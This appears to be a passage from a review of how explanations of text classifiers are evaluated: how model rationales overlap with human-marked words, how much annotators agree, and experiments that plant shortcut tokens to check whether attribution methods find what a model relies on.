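| News articles: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
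| Climate claims with Wikipedia evidence | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

The news articles come from a collection about forced labour, and 945 tokens is the average for the whole collection. Agreement is highest on the shortest texts, but length can't fully explain the differences, because the climate texts are much shorter than the news articles and agreement on them is still lower than on three of the four news tasks. Brandl and Eberle attribute the differences among the news tasks to keywords. Evidence of overtime tends to contain words like "hours" and "day", while evidence that someone is vulnerable can take almost any form.

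The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the models. The prompt asked for a limited number of single words for the film sentences, but for parts of the text for the news articles. The climate annotations distinguish supporting from contradicting words, which makes a match harder. The three climate annotators also had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other.

For the film sentences and news articles, Brandl and Eberle requested a self-explanation only after a correct answer, and for the climate claims they scored only evidence that the model had classified correctly. This avoids explanations of labels the model didn't choose, but the study can't show which words mislead these models into wrong answers. The only model fault it could detect is a right answer for a bad reason. The filter also leaves each model with a different set of texts. On abuse of vulnerability, classification F1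 was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.57 for Mistral, so their kappas may come from quite different articles.

### What masking showed about self-explanations

Brandl and Eberle also tested whether the words mattered to the models. On the film sentences and news articles, they hid words step by step and tracked the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. Self-explanations produced the steepest drops, especially within the first 5–10% of words. They did at least as well as human rationales and better than two attribution methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

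The comparison with attributions favored the self-explanations. A self-explanation is an unordered list of words, so Brandl and Eberle had to choose the order in which to hide them. They based that order on the outcome the test measures, at each step hiding the words whose removal reduced the gap most, while the attributions kept their own order. When they hid the self-explained words in random order instead, the drop was weaker and the sharp early dip disappeared.

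Human rationales got the same favourable ordering, so comparing them with self-explanations is fairer. The result suggests that where a model lists words the person left out, some of those words really do affect its prediction. (A longer list also offers more words to choose from, which could account for part of the advantage.)

On the news articles, the gap often shrank quickly, then partly recovered as more words were removed. Brandl and Eberle think removing an influential phrase can change what the remaining evidence means.

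Many of the highest attribution scores also went to structural markers, such as the one that opens the input, which carry no information about film reviews or forced labour. Brandl and Eberle point out that the models need these markers for their internal processing, so the scores may be accurate. But people never saw the markers, so they couldn't have selected them. The markers can therefore lower overlap even when neither the attribution method nor the model is at fault, and researchers could reasonably drop them before measuring overlap.

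Formatting tokens were also common among the attributed words that mattered most in the masking test. For abuse of vulnerability, they made up 32% of those words for Mistral, 17% for Llama and Qwen, and 6% for Gemma, compared with 2–3% in human rationales. About 12% of all tokens in the news collection are formatting tokens, so they are clearly overrepresented in Mistral's attributions but underrepresented in Gemma's. Part of the difference between models and people therefore comes from people avoiding these tokens.

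### Do attributions or self-explanations agree more with people?

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. It studied three open models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and found attributions more faithful than self-explanations and, in most cases, closer to human rationales.

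One difference is that they kept the texts the models got wrong. They asked the models to explain the correct label when measuring overlap, and the predicted label when measuring faithfulness. The open models initially did little better than chance on e-SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. So for many texts, they measured overlap on an explanation of an answer the model had not given, and faithfulness on a different explanation.

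Which type of explanation agreed more with people also depended on the dataset, so there doesn't seem to be a general answer. On FEVER, Llama 3's self-explanations had a token F1 of 28.8 and its gradient × input attributions 35.3, but random words scored 33.9, so the attributions barely beat chance. On short biographies where the task was to identify a medical occupation, the self-explanations scored 60.0 and the attributions 45.6.

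### Larger and newer models

Overlap tends to rise with model size. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each model labelled a text, tried to change its own label with as little editing as possible, and labelled the edited version. The overlap score was the share of edits that fell on words people had marked, so it measures precision, not recall. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.78. On the film reviews, it rose from 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.59 for the largest, and the share of edited reviews that the model labelled differently rose from 12% to 87%.

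Kalyvas and colleagues treat a changed label as evidence of faithfulness. This is only partly convincing, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" could change the answer of almost any good sentiment classifier, even one that had relied on another word. Larger models may be better at editing text rather than more faithful.

Their most useful result for interpreting overlap came from changing the prompt so that the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then edited only those. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, this raised overlap from 0.43 to 0.60 but lowered the share of successful edits from 92% to 82%. The original classification step was the same under both prompts, so the explanation looked more human without any change in how the model classified the reviews.

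Agreement between models and people may also have a limit. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared 18 model configurations with ordinary readers, not with annotators justifying a label. Newer and larger models agreed more with readers, but none agreed with them detectably more than another reader did. Agreement between models kept rising past the level of agreement between readers. If human rationales behave similarly, several models selecting the same words is weak evidence that people would select them too.

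### What a correlation between accuracy and overlap can show

BERT was the most accurate of the three early models and often had the highest overlap, which Atanasova and colleagues took as a sign that performance and agreement with people are correlated. Such a correlation can help predict how overlap will change when someone switches to a better model. The comparison with untrained networks also shows that training can raise overlap, so at least some of the agreement comes from what the model learned.

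This correlation doesn't show that accurate models rely on the words people mark, because part of it can come from averaging overlap across correct and incorrect predictions. In an invented example, two models both have an overlap of 0.65 on texts they classify correctly and 0.40 on their mistakes. One is right 89% of the time and the other 77%, so their average overlaps are 0.62 and 0.59. That gap of 0.03 comes entirely from the difference in accuracy. BERT's actual lead over the CNN on e-SNLI, with gradient × input and the L2 norm, was only 0.04.

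Scoring only correct answers removes this effect and makes the correlation look much less reliable. Brandl and Eberle found that Gemma had some of the highest agreement with people on the news articles, despite having the lowest average classification score of the four models. Mistral classified Danish film sentences almost as well as English ones (0.96 versus 0.98), but its kappa in Danish was only 0.32. Choosing a label and listing the words that support it seem to be partly separate skills.

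Following one model through training is a better design than comparing architectures, because much more stays the same. Fayyaz and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the open models, that is, training them further on each task. As Llama 3 became more accurate on e-SNLI, the overlap of its gradient × input attributions rose from 44.6 to 49.2, while that of its self-explanations fell from 43.1 to 30.0. Accuracy and self-explanation overlap had a correlation of −0.90 over the ten rounds of training. On FEVER, the same correlation for the same model was +0.86. (Successive rounds of one training run are not independent, so any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly.)

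On e-SNLI, the words Llama 3 relies on cannot have become both more and less like the human rationales. At least one of the two overlap trends must reflect something else. For example, the model may have become worse at listing words after training that rewarded only labels. We cannot tell from the overlap scores alone which trend to believe.

People and models can also agree on labels for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people and language models on ethical judgments, using categories of reasons instead of marked words. In one case, both people and models rejected an excuse involving a toll booth. Most people rejected it because it was irrelevant to the duty in question, while every model classified the case as morally wrong. Across models, high agreement with people's labels did not predict similar reasons.

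## Studies of annotators: how far people agree with each other

An overlap score assumes that one set of marked words is the correct answer. Giving several people the same text tests that assumption. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labeled ten film reviews as positive or negative, and most also selected the words that supported their choice. The labels were nearly unanimous, but the selected words varied a lot. One review calls its film the "worst movie I have seen". All 18 people in one group selected "worst", but only nine selected the whole phrase. On that phrase alone, the explanation "worst" gets a token F1 of 1 against someone who marked just that word, and 0.33 against someone who marked all five.

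### Agreement figures and what they measure

Sullivan and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works for any number of annotators:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often annotators disagree about a word, and D_e is how often they would disagree if the same marks fell on words at random. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same measure for two hate-speech datasets, one in English and one in Portuguese. Brandl and Eberle report Cohen's kappa for their climate annotations and intersection-over-union for the forced-labour news articles.

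| Texts | Annotators per text | Agreement on labels | Agreement on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten film reviews | 18 per version of the task | α 0.8–1.0 | α about 0.3 |
| HateXplain (social media posts, English) | 3 | α 0.42 | α 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Instagram comments, Portuguese) | 2 | α 0.75 | α 0.62 |
| Climate-Fever (evidence for climate claims) | 3 | not given | κ 0.36 |
| Forced-labour news articles | 2 | F1 0.81 | IoU 0.73 |

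These figures can't be ranked against each other, because different measures give different values for the same marks. If two people each mark ten words of a 100-word text and six of those words are the same, their token F1 is 0.60, their IoU is 0.43, and their kappa and alpha are both 0.56. If the text had only 20 words, F1 and IoU would stay the same, but kappa would fall to 0.20, because two people who each mark half of a text will often choose the same words by chance. The measures also differ on Brandl and Eberle's climate annotations, where kappa is 0.36 but macro F1, which averages the F1 of each category of word, including unmarked words, is 0.57.

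The forced-labour annotators probably did agree better than the others, since an IoU of 0.73 on a single text corresponds to an F1 of 0.84. But the figure comes from only 100 of the 989 articles, and a single person marked each of the rest. (More than half of the articles have no label and so nothing to mark. Counting those as agreement would raise the figure.)

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited crowd workers whose past clients had accepted more than 80% of their work. On commonsense questions, about 17% of their submissions contained no marks, although the instructions said these would be rejected. With a cutoff of 95%, this fell to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word, or marked words that seemed random.

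Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The people in the film-review study must have read the reviews to agree so well on the labels. The three climate annotators received personal instruction, and one of them co-wrote the study, but their texts were difficult. For example, the claim that the polar bear population has been growing doesn't specify a period or place, so people can reasonably differ about which evidence is relevant.

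### What the instructions change

In principle, agreement between annotators depends heavily on whether the guidelines require comprehensive rationales or only sufficient ones. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough to justify a positive label. If the guidelines require only a sufficient rationale, one annotator can mark "superb" and another "moving", and their overlap will be zero even though both followed the instructions. If the guidelines require a comprehensive rationale, both annotators should mark both words.

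The experimental evidence is less clear. Sullivan and colleagues randomly assigned people to six wordings of the instructions, including one that asked for "ALL words and phrases" and one that asked for the most important ones. The median person selected between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the wording, and the differences were not statistically significant. People given the same wording differed more. Under Zaidan and colleagues' original wording, a quarter of people selected less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter selected more than 18.2%. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between the original and the exhaustive film-review rationales in ERASER (7.45% against 19.1%), so some of that gap may come from who did the marking.

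The interface had a larger effect than the wording. The median person selected 14.2% of the text when people could drag across several words at once, but only 5.7% when they had to click each word separately. When clicking, people also chose more single adjectives and fewer phrases. A comparison between a model explanation and these selections therefore partly reflects how the interface worked.

More precise instructions can increase agreement between annotators. Chiang and Lee gave workers the correct label and asked them to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in that label. On film-review sentences, workers marked 21% of the words under this instruction, compared with 29–38% under vaguer ones, and agreed with each other more. On commonsense questions, agreement did not clearly improve.

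These differences can change which explanation method seems best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods on one BERT model and 100 film-review sentences, using kappa with whichever of three annotators matched best:

| How workers were guided | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Follow examples that mark long phrases | 0.34 | 0.41 |

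Integrated gradients wins in the first row and loses in the second, with the same model and the same sentences. (The explanations were also longer in the second row, because Chiang and Lee matched their length to the human marks.)

Nearly all guidelines ask only for evidence in favour of the chosen label. Sullivan and colleagues also asked some people to mark evidence for the opposite label, and the median person marked 3.5–4.8% of the words. In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a person who marks "acting" and "superb" as evidence for a positive label would probably also mark "thin" if asked for evidence against it. An explanation that includes "thin" loses points only because the guidelines didn't ask for opposing evidence.

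### Labels supplied or chosen

When researchers supply the label, as Chiang and Lee did, all annotators justify the same answer, but some have to defend one they would not have given. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, therefore let people choose their own labels, citing evidence that people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

In their study, six annotators, one from each of six demographic groups, labelled each text. All six chose the same label for 209 of 480 sentences from product and service reviews, 152 of 263 film-review sentences and 161 of 500 commonsense questions. If the labels had been supplied, then for most of the product and service review sentences and most of the commonsense questions, at least one annotator would have had to justify an answer they would not have chosen.

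When people choose their own labels, they sometimes choose different ones, and rationales for different labels aren't comparable. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues therefore compared rationales only on texts where all six labels matched, which are probably the easier ones. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned the same people and texts to both procedures to isolate the effect of supplying labels. Brandl and Eberle used one set of film sentences with chosen labels and another with supplied labels, and the language models' agreement with people was mostly moderate on both. But the annotators also differed, with crowd workers for the first set and trained linguists for the second.

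### Whose rationale?

The six groups combined two age bands (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White). Each person labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported each label. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues excluded people whose survey answers didn't match their recruitment profile, which left 744 of the 929 people.

Token F1 between groups ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 on the product reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 on the film sentences and 0.41 to 0.52 on the commonsense questions. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues interpret the differences as systematic disagreement between groups, but each text had only one annotator per group, so they could not measure how far two people from the same group agree. The figures show that individuals disagree a lot, but not how much of this comes from age or ethnicity.

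The low scores on commonsense questions are surprising because Chiang and Lee had found higher agreement on such questions than on film sentences. Both teams told annotators to mark the words whose removal would lower their confidence, but Chiang and Lee's workers marked 20% of the words, while Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' annotators marked 33%. Chiang and Lee had hand-picked unambiguous questions and screened their workers, so even identically worded instructions don't guarantee comparable rationales.

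Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared each group's rationales with explanations of 16 transformer models from the BERT generation, using LRP and a method based on attention weights. With LRP, the average token F1 between models and people was 0.29, and the best- and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on average. On the two review datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnicity, except for White annotators on the film sentences. The researchers conclude that models align best with older and White annotators and may be less robust for others.

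Two calculations from their published figures weaken this conclusion. First, the models' average score is close to chance. Annotators marked a little under a third of the words, and the explanations had the same average length, so randomly chosen words would also score about 0.3. Second, in all six comparisons of older and younger annotators, including the exception, the models better matched the group that had marked more words. Marking more words raises the overlap expected by chance, so some or all of the age difference could come from how many words each group marked.

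### Combining several people's marks

Most datasets merge several annotators' marks before scoring. Muscato and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. A *majority-vote rationale* keeps the words that more than half of the annotators marked. A *union rationale* keeps every word that any annotator marked. A *graded rationale*, which they call soft, weights each word by how many annotators marked it.

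Suppose three people mark the film sentence. The first marks "superb", the second "acting" and "superb", and the third "but", "acting" and "superb". An explanation consists of "but", "superb" and "plot".

| Way of combining (illustrative) | Human rationale | Score of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | acting, superb | F1 0.40 |
| Union | but, acting, superb | F1 0.67 |
| Graded | superb 1, acting 0.67, but 0.33 | covers 67% of the total weight |

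Majority vote discards "but", although one careful reader thought it mattered. It also discards every word when three people each mark a different word that would be enough on its own, because no word has a majority. With only two annotators, a word that one of them marked has half the votes, so the rule for ties determines whether majority vote keeps all the words either person marked (the union) or only the words both marked. The union keeps minority readings, but also every careless mark.

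Graded rationales preserve the most information, but they need enough annotators. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people selected each word and compared the counts between pairs of wordings. The correlations were 0.56 to 0.65 with three randomly chosen people per wording, and 0.91 to 0.95 with all 18. The combined marks of a large group are therefore quite stable even though its members disagree, and three people give only a rough estimate of them. Researchers can also use graded rationales to train models, as well as to score explanations.

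### Do people report how they decided?

Even perfect agreement between annotators would not show that the words they marked led them to the label. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, draws on psychology to argue that people can judge something without being able to explain their judgement. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why in any detail.

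People's reports about their own thinking can also be wrong. Tan cites a classic paper on this by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), and a study of admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. An annotator might label a review negative because they dislike its sarcastic tone, then look for a word to justify the label. People also leave out of everyday explanations whatever they take for granted, which may be why a reader who understands "but" in the film sentence doesn't think to mark it.

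Marked words give even less information than a written explanation, because they don't show how the evidence leads to the label. Some labels also have no evidence to mark. For example, no particular word in a comment proves that the comment contains no personal attack.

Tan's argument rests on research about explanation in general, and none of the psychology experiments it cites tested people highlighting text. The argument applies less to tasks with agreed rules, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, because annotators can point to what the rules require without examining their own minds. It still makes overlap a poor test of whether a model reasons as people do, because the highlights may not record how people reason.

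### When overlap is a suitable measure

Sen and colleagues argue that how useful an overlap score is depends on the task and on who will use the result. For a spellchecker, comparing its explanation with a person's can help a user decide whether to accept its corrections. For sexism or hate speech, the same comparison is much less useful to a moderator, because people dispute the concepts. A classifier of moral values may have lower overlap than a sentiment classifier just because its subject is more contested and harder to tie to particular words.

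Whether to compare a system's evidence with people's also depends on the system's purpose. Someone who wants it to replicate human judgement, such as a recruiter, has a reason to do so, preferably giving more weight to the more important words, but a social scientist looking for unexpected patterns in a collection of texts does not.

Annotators can also mark the wrong thing. In Sen and colleagues' example, "women are terrible drivers", someone who marks only "terrible" misses the generalisation about women that makes the sentence sexist. A model that reacts to any harsh word would match this annotation exactly.

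A dataset's topic does not reliably predict how well its annotators agree. The two hate-speech datasets have higher alphas for rationales than the ten film reviews, although sentiment is supposed to be the easier case. Differences in text length and annotators could explain this. It is safer to measure agreement on the dataset at hand.

### The annotator agreement ceiling

Suppose two people's rationales have an average token F1 of 0.60 with each other, and a model explanation has an average of 0.55 with a person's rationale (both figures are illustrative). The *annotator agreement ceiling* here is 0.60, and the model is 0.05 below it. Compared with a perfect score of 1.0, the model seems to miss almost half of what it should find, but a second person who understands the task and has read the same instructions would miss nearly as much.

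The model reaches 0.55/0.60, or 92%, of the ceiling. If random words would score 0.30, counting only the improvement over chance is fairer and gives (0.55 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30), or 83%. A score near 1.0 would be suspicious, because the explanation would have to reproduce one person's habits, such as whether they mark whole phrases or single adjectives, and those habits have little to do with the evidence for the label.

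The ceiling is useful for comparison, but an explanation can exceed it by picking only the most obvious words. If three people all mark "superb" and each adds a different second word, any two of them have an F1 of 0.50. An explanation consisting of "superb" alone has an F1 of 0.67 with each of them.

Comparing model-human agreement fairly with agreement between humans requires the same texts, instructions and measure for both. If the human rationale is a majority vote, the ceiling should come from comparing one person with the majority of the others. Brandl and Eberle's climate results nearly allow such a comparison. The best language model's kappa was low, at 0.24, but this is about two thirds of what the annotators reached with each other. The comparison is approximate because the models' scores use the combined marks of all three annotators and leave out misclassified evidence.

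## Controlled experiments: testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

Annotator agreement provides a fair standard for judging overlap, but it doesn't show what the model relies on. Experimenters can solve this by training a model to rely on something they chose. They plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that determines the label, and check that the model learned it. If an explanation method then highlights other words, the explanation is wrong, regardless of what a person would have marked.

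### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for text classifiers. It begins with four methods' explanations of the same BERT prediction for a sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that names were affecting the labels could not tell from these scores whether they were.

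Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut to test, such as a single word whose presence decides the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set each label by the shortcut alone, whatever the text says. Add these texts to the original training data. Also make a synthetic test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data. Both should classify ordinary test texts about equally well.
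4. Run both models on the synthetic test set. The first should be right almost every time, the second only half the time.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the words of every synthetic text.
6. Check whether the planted words are at the top of the ranking.

The planted words are tokens, "#0" and "#1", that occur nowhere in the original data. For example, the training data might contain "The plot is thin but #0 the acting is superb" with a negative label. A faithful explanation of the trained model's prediction would rank "#0" first and would not overlap with any sensible human rationale.

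Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. With a *single token*, "#0" means one label and "#1" the other. With a *token in context*, "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token is also present. With an *ordered pair*, both tokens are present and the first one decides the label. The last two imitate patterns like "3 out of 10" in a review, where "3" means nothing by itself. For these two, the team also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a lone token would not predict the label.

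They planted each shortcut in three datasets: short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The models were BERT and an LSTM. On the nine synthetic test sets, models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average for any dataset, so the models trained with the shortcut could still do the original task.

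### Results by model

The main score is the precision of the top of the ranking. If the shortcut has two tokens, it is the share of the top two words that are planted tokens. These are the ranges across the three datasets:

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
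| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME (3,000 copies) | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its lowest score, 0.87, was on the long film reviews. Gradient × input never scored above 0.59. That is far better than chance, since randomly guessing one token in a 20-word sentence has a precision of about 0.05, but it would still usually mislead a developer looking for a shortcut.

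The order is nearly reversed for the LSTM. Gradient × input ranked the planted token first in every single-token test, while the L2 norm found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. On toxic comments with a token in context, finding both tokens required going 26 words down the L2 ranking on average, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

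A method that works well on one pattern can do poorly on another, even for the same model. On the LSTM, gradient × input scored perfectly on single tokens but only 0.35 when the shortcut in the long film reviews was a token in context. Results also depend on a method's settings. For the ordered pair in short sentences, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 on BERT with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token.

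An explanation method therefore has to be checked on the type of model and the type of pattern it will be used for. The low overlap that Atanasova and colleagues found for their LSTM may be partly method error, at least for the L2 norm, which is much less accurate on LSTMs in the planted tests. Their averaged and L2-norm gradients had almost equal overlap for BERT on e-SNLI, but on planted shortcuts one is poor and the other nearly perfect. Brandl and Eberle, and Fayyaz and colleagues, applied gradient × input to newer language models. The method failed on BERT, which is a reason to test it on those models before interpreting its overlap, but doesn't prove that it fails on them.

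These figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is too large and consistent for that to matter.

### Removing every other source of evidence

In Bastings and colleagues' mixed data, five sixths of the texts are ordinary, and the model still has to read them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) went further in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They replaced the original labels with random ones, so that no existing feature predicted the label, and then changed each input according to its new label. A model without access to the change would be right about half the time. The chance that it would get at least 95% of 200 test items right is far below one in a trillion.

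In their first experiments, they marked one class of bird photographs by blurring part of each picture, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall on the altered region. The best method, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, put 69% of it there. The region covered 40% of the picture on average, so a method that spread its scores evenly would have put 40% there.

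The explanation methods often did worse on pictures without the watermark. A network can learn "watermark means positive, no watermark means negative", so that it answers "negative" because the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues count the place where the watermark would have been as the correct area to highlight, but few methods highlight an empty corner. Text has the same problem when a label depends on something being absent, such as "no personal attack".

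For text, they used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, although they were the only evidence for the label.

A harder version added decoys by choosing the articles at random in one half of each review, while those in the other half still depended on the label. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the decoys received about the same. The results also varied a lot between runs. In one run with the useful articles in the first half, attention fell only on them, but this pattern disappeared when the team repeated the training.

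Zhou and colleagues also tested classifiers built from a selector and a predictor, like the one in the "Iran" example. These did much better, and in the simple version their selections of articles were almost correct. With decoys present, they sometimes skipped useful articles and selected useless ones, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. Listing the decoys is accurate in the sense that the predictor receives them, but a reader would wrongly conclude that they affected the label.

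The team advises developers to do a "dry run" before explaining the real model, by training a similar model that must use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method highlights that feature.

### Rules that combine several features

A single planted feature is the easiest case. Real predictions often depend on combinations of features, as in the sensible reading of "but" in the film sentence. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) studies such combinations in images. Its benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black pictures that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Two of its seven rules depend on one object, such as "positive if the large box is present". The other five depend on several, such as "if the small box is present, the large box determines the label; otherwise the letter does".

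They scored each method by the share of its attribution that fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as success. On the simple rules, most methods passed on average. On the complex rules, even the strongest methods, including integrated gradients, only just reached the threshold on average, and with one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects under any complex rule. Integrated gradients tended to highlight every object in the picture, so its output looked much the same whichever rule the network had learned.

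Irrelevant objects also attracted attribution just by being visible, even when the rule was simple. All methods did worse when the team replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, and in the worst cases they were far below the threshold even on simple rules.

The plain gradient was one of the weakest methods in this experiment, although its L2 norm did best on BERT. The experiment used convolutional networks on images, so its results are weak evidence about text. But the drop in scores from one object to several resembles the drop from one planted token to two.

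### Does the model use what the designer planted?

All of these experiments infer what the model relies on from the data and the model's accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that designing the data doesn't guarantee what the network uses. A network that tells squares from circles perfectly might rely on the whole square, its edges or just its corners.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with two training pictures, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The experimenter would count both objects as the correct explanation. The trained network classified both pictures correctly. It was still 100% right when shown only the edge objects, but 50% right when shown only the central ones. It had ignored the central objects, so a faithful explanation would have left them out and lost points for it. The experiment is very small,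 but one counterexample is enough to make the logical point.

Researchers still commonly infer from high test accuracy that a model relies on the intended feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses images of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds, drawn from the same pool for every class. The researchers take about 99% test accuracy as a sign that their classifiers rely on the shape. Because the classes share backgrounds, the classifiers can't be relying on the background, but the accuracy doesn't show which parts of the shape they use.

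Bastings and colleagues' verification largely answers the objection for single tokens. A text model receives each token as a unit, so it cannot rely on only part of one. The observed accuracies also rule out two ways the model could have learned only "#0". If it classified all other texts by sentiment, it would be right on about half of the texts containing "#1" and would score about 75% overall on the synthetic film-review tests. If it instead gave label 1 to every text without "#0", it would fail on ordinary reviews.

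The case for two-token shortcuts is weaker. The main accuracy figures cover texts with the complete shortcut and texts with none of it, so a model that relied on "#0" alone would pass both checks. An explanation that ranked "#0" first and the context token far down would then be faithful but score only 0.5, roughly what the L2 norm scored on the LSTM. This probably isn't what happened, because the training data included texts with only one of the tokens, which should have discouraged such a model, and other methods ranked both tokens fairly high on the same LSTMs. Testing the models on texts with only one of the two tokens would settle it. Kim and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their pictures, checking accuracy separately on each combination of objects their rules covered.

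Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to skip training and set the network's weights by hand. Their main network receives a picture with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. Its basic part is a test of whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

The result is 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise. "Greater than 4" minus "greater than 5" is therefore 1 only for the number 5. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values, recognise a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the output, and the experimenters know the direction of the effect from how the network was built.

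Integrated gradients passed the test when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was plain black, which many applications use by default. LIME passed or failed depending on how the picture was divided into regions. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong.

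Failing such a test shows that a method can fail on networks of this type, but passing is little evidence that it works on other networks. Knowing the cause of a failure, such as a slightly wrong baseline, is more useful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they didn't test transformers or text. Hao built LSTMs for text by hand in 2020, but Bastings and colleagues caution that findings from such networks may not hold for real datasets.

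### From planted tokens to ordinary language

If results on planted shortcuts carried over to natural text, they would provide the missing term in the triangle inequality, the distance between the explanation and the model's reliance. In the film example, the explanation was 0.75 away from the human rationale. A method that typically finds one of two relevant words has an IoU of 1/3 with the model's reliance, or a distance of 0.67, so the model's reliance and the human rationale must differ by at least 0.08. If the distance were instead 0.01, close to what the L2 norm achieved on most of BERT's two-token shortcuts, they would have to differ by at least 0.74.

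Such figures probably do not carry over unchanged to real reviews. A planted token predicts the label perfectly, has no meaning and is the only evidence for the label. In a real review, the evidence is spread across "superb", "moving" and a dozen other words, most of which also occur in negative reviews. Bastings and colleagues chose tokens absent from the data partly to make them matter more to the model. The kind of word may also affect the results, since *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey that covers shortcuts in prompts, notes that language models reportedly pick up phrases and content words more readily than words like "the".

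Kim and colleagues regard performance on artificial tasks as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic ones, and their results with stadium backgrounds support this. On that view, a method's failure on an artificial task is more informative than its success. This is mostly right, but a method might also fail because a planted token is so unusual. One could plant familiar words instead, as long as the data contain no counterexamples.

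Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, considered earlier tests with planted shortcuts too extreme, so they designed a milder one. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. The model correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% when the researchers substituted the name linked to negative reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched their usual label only 80% of the time.

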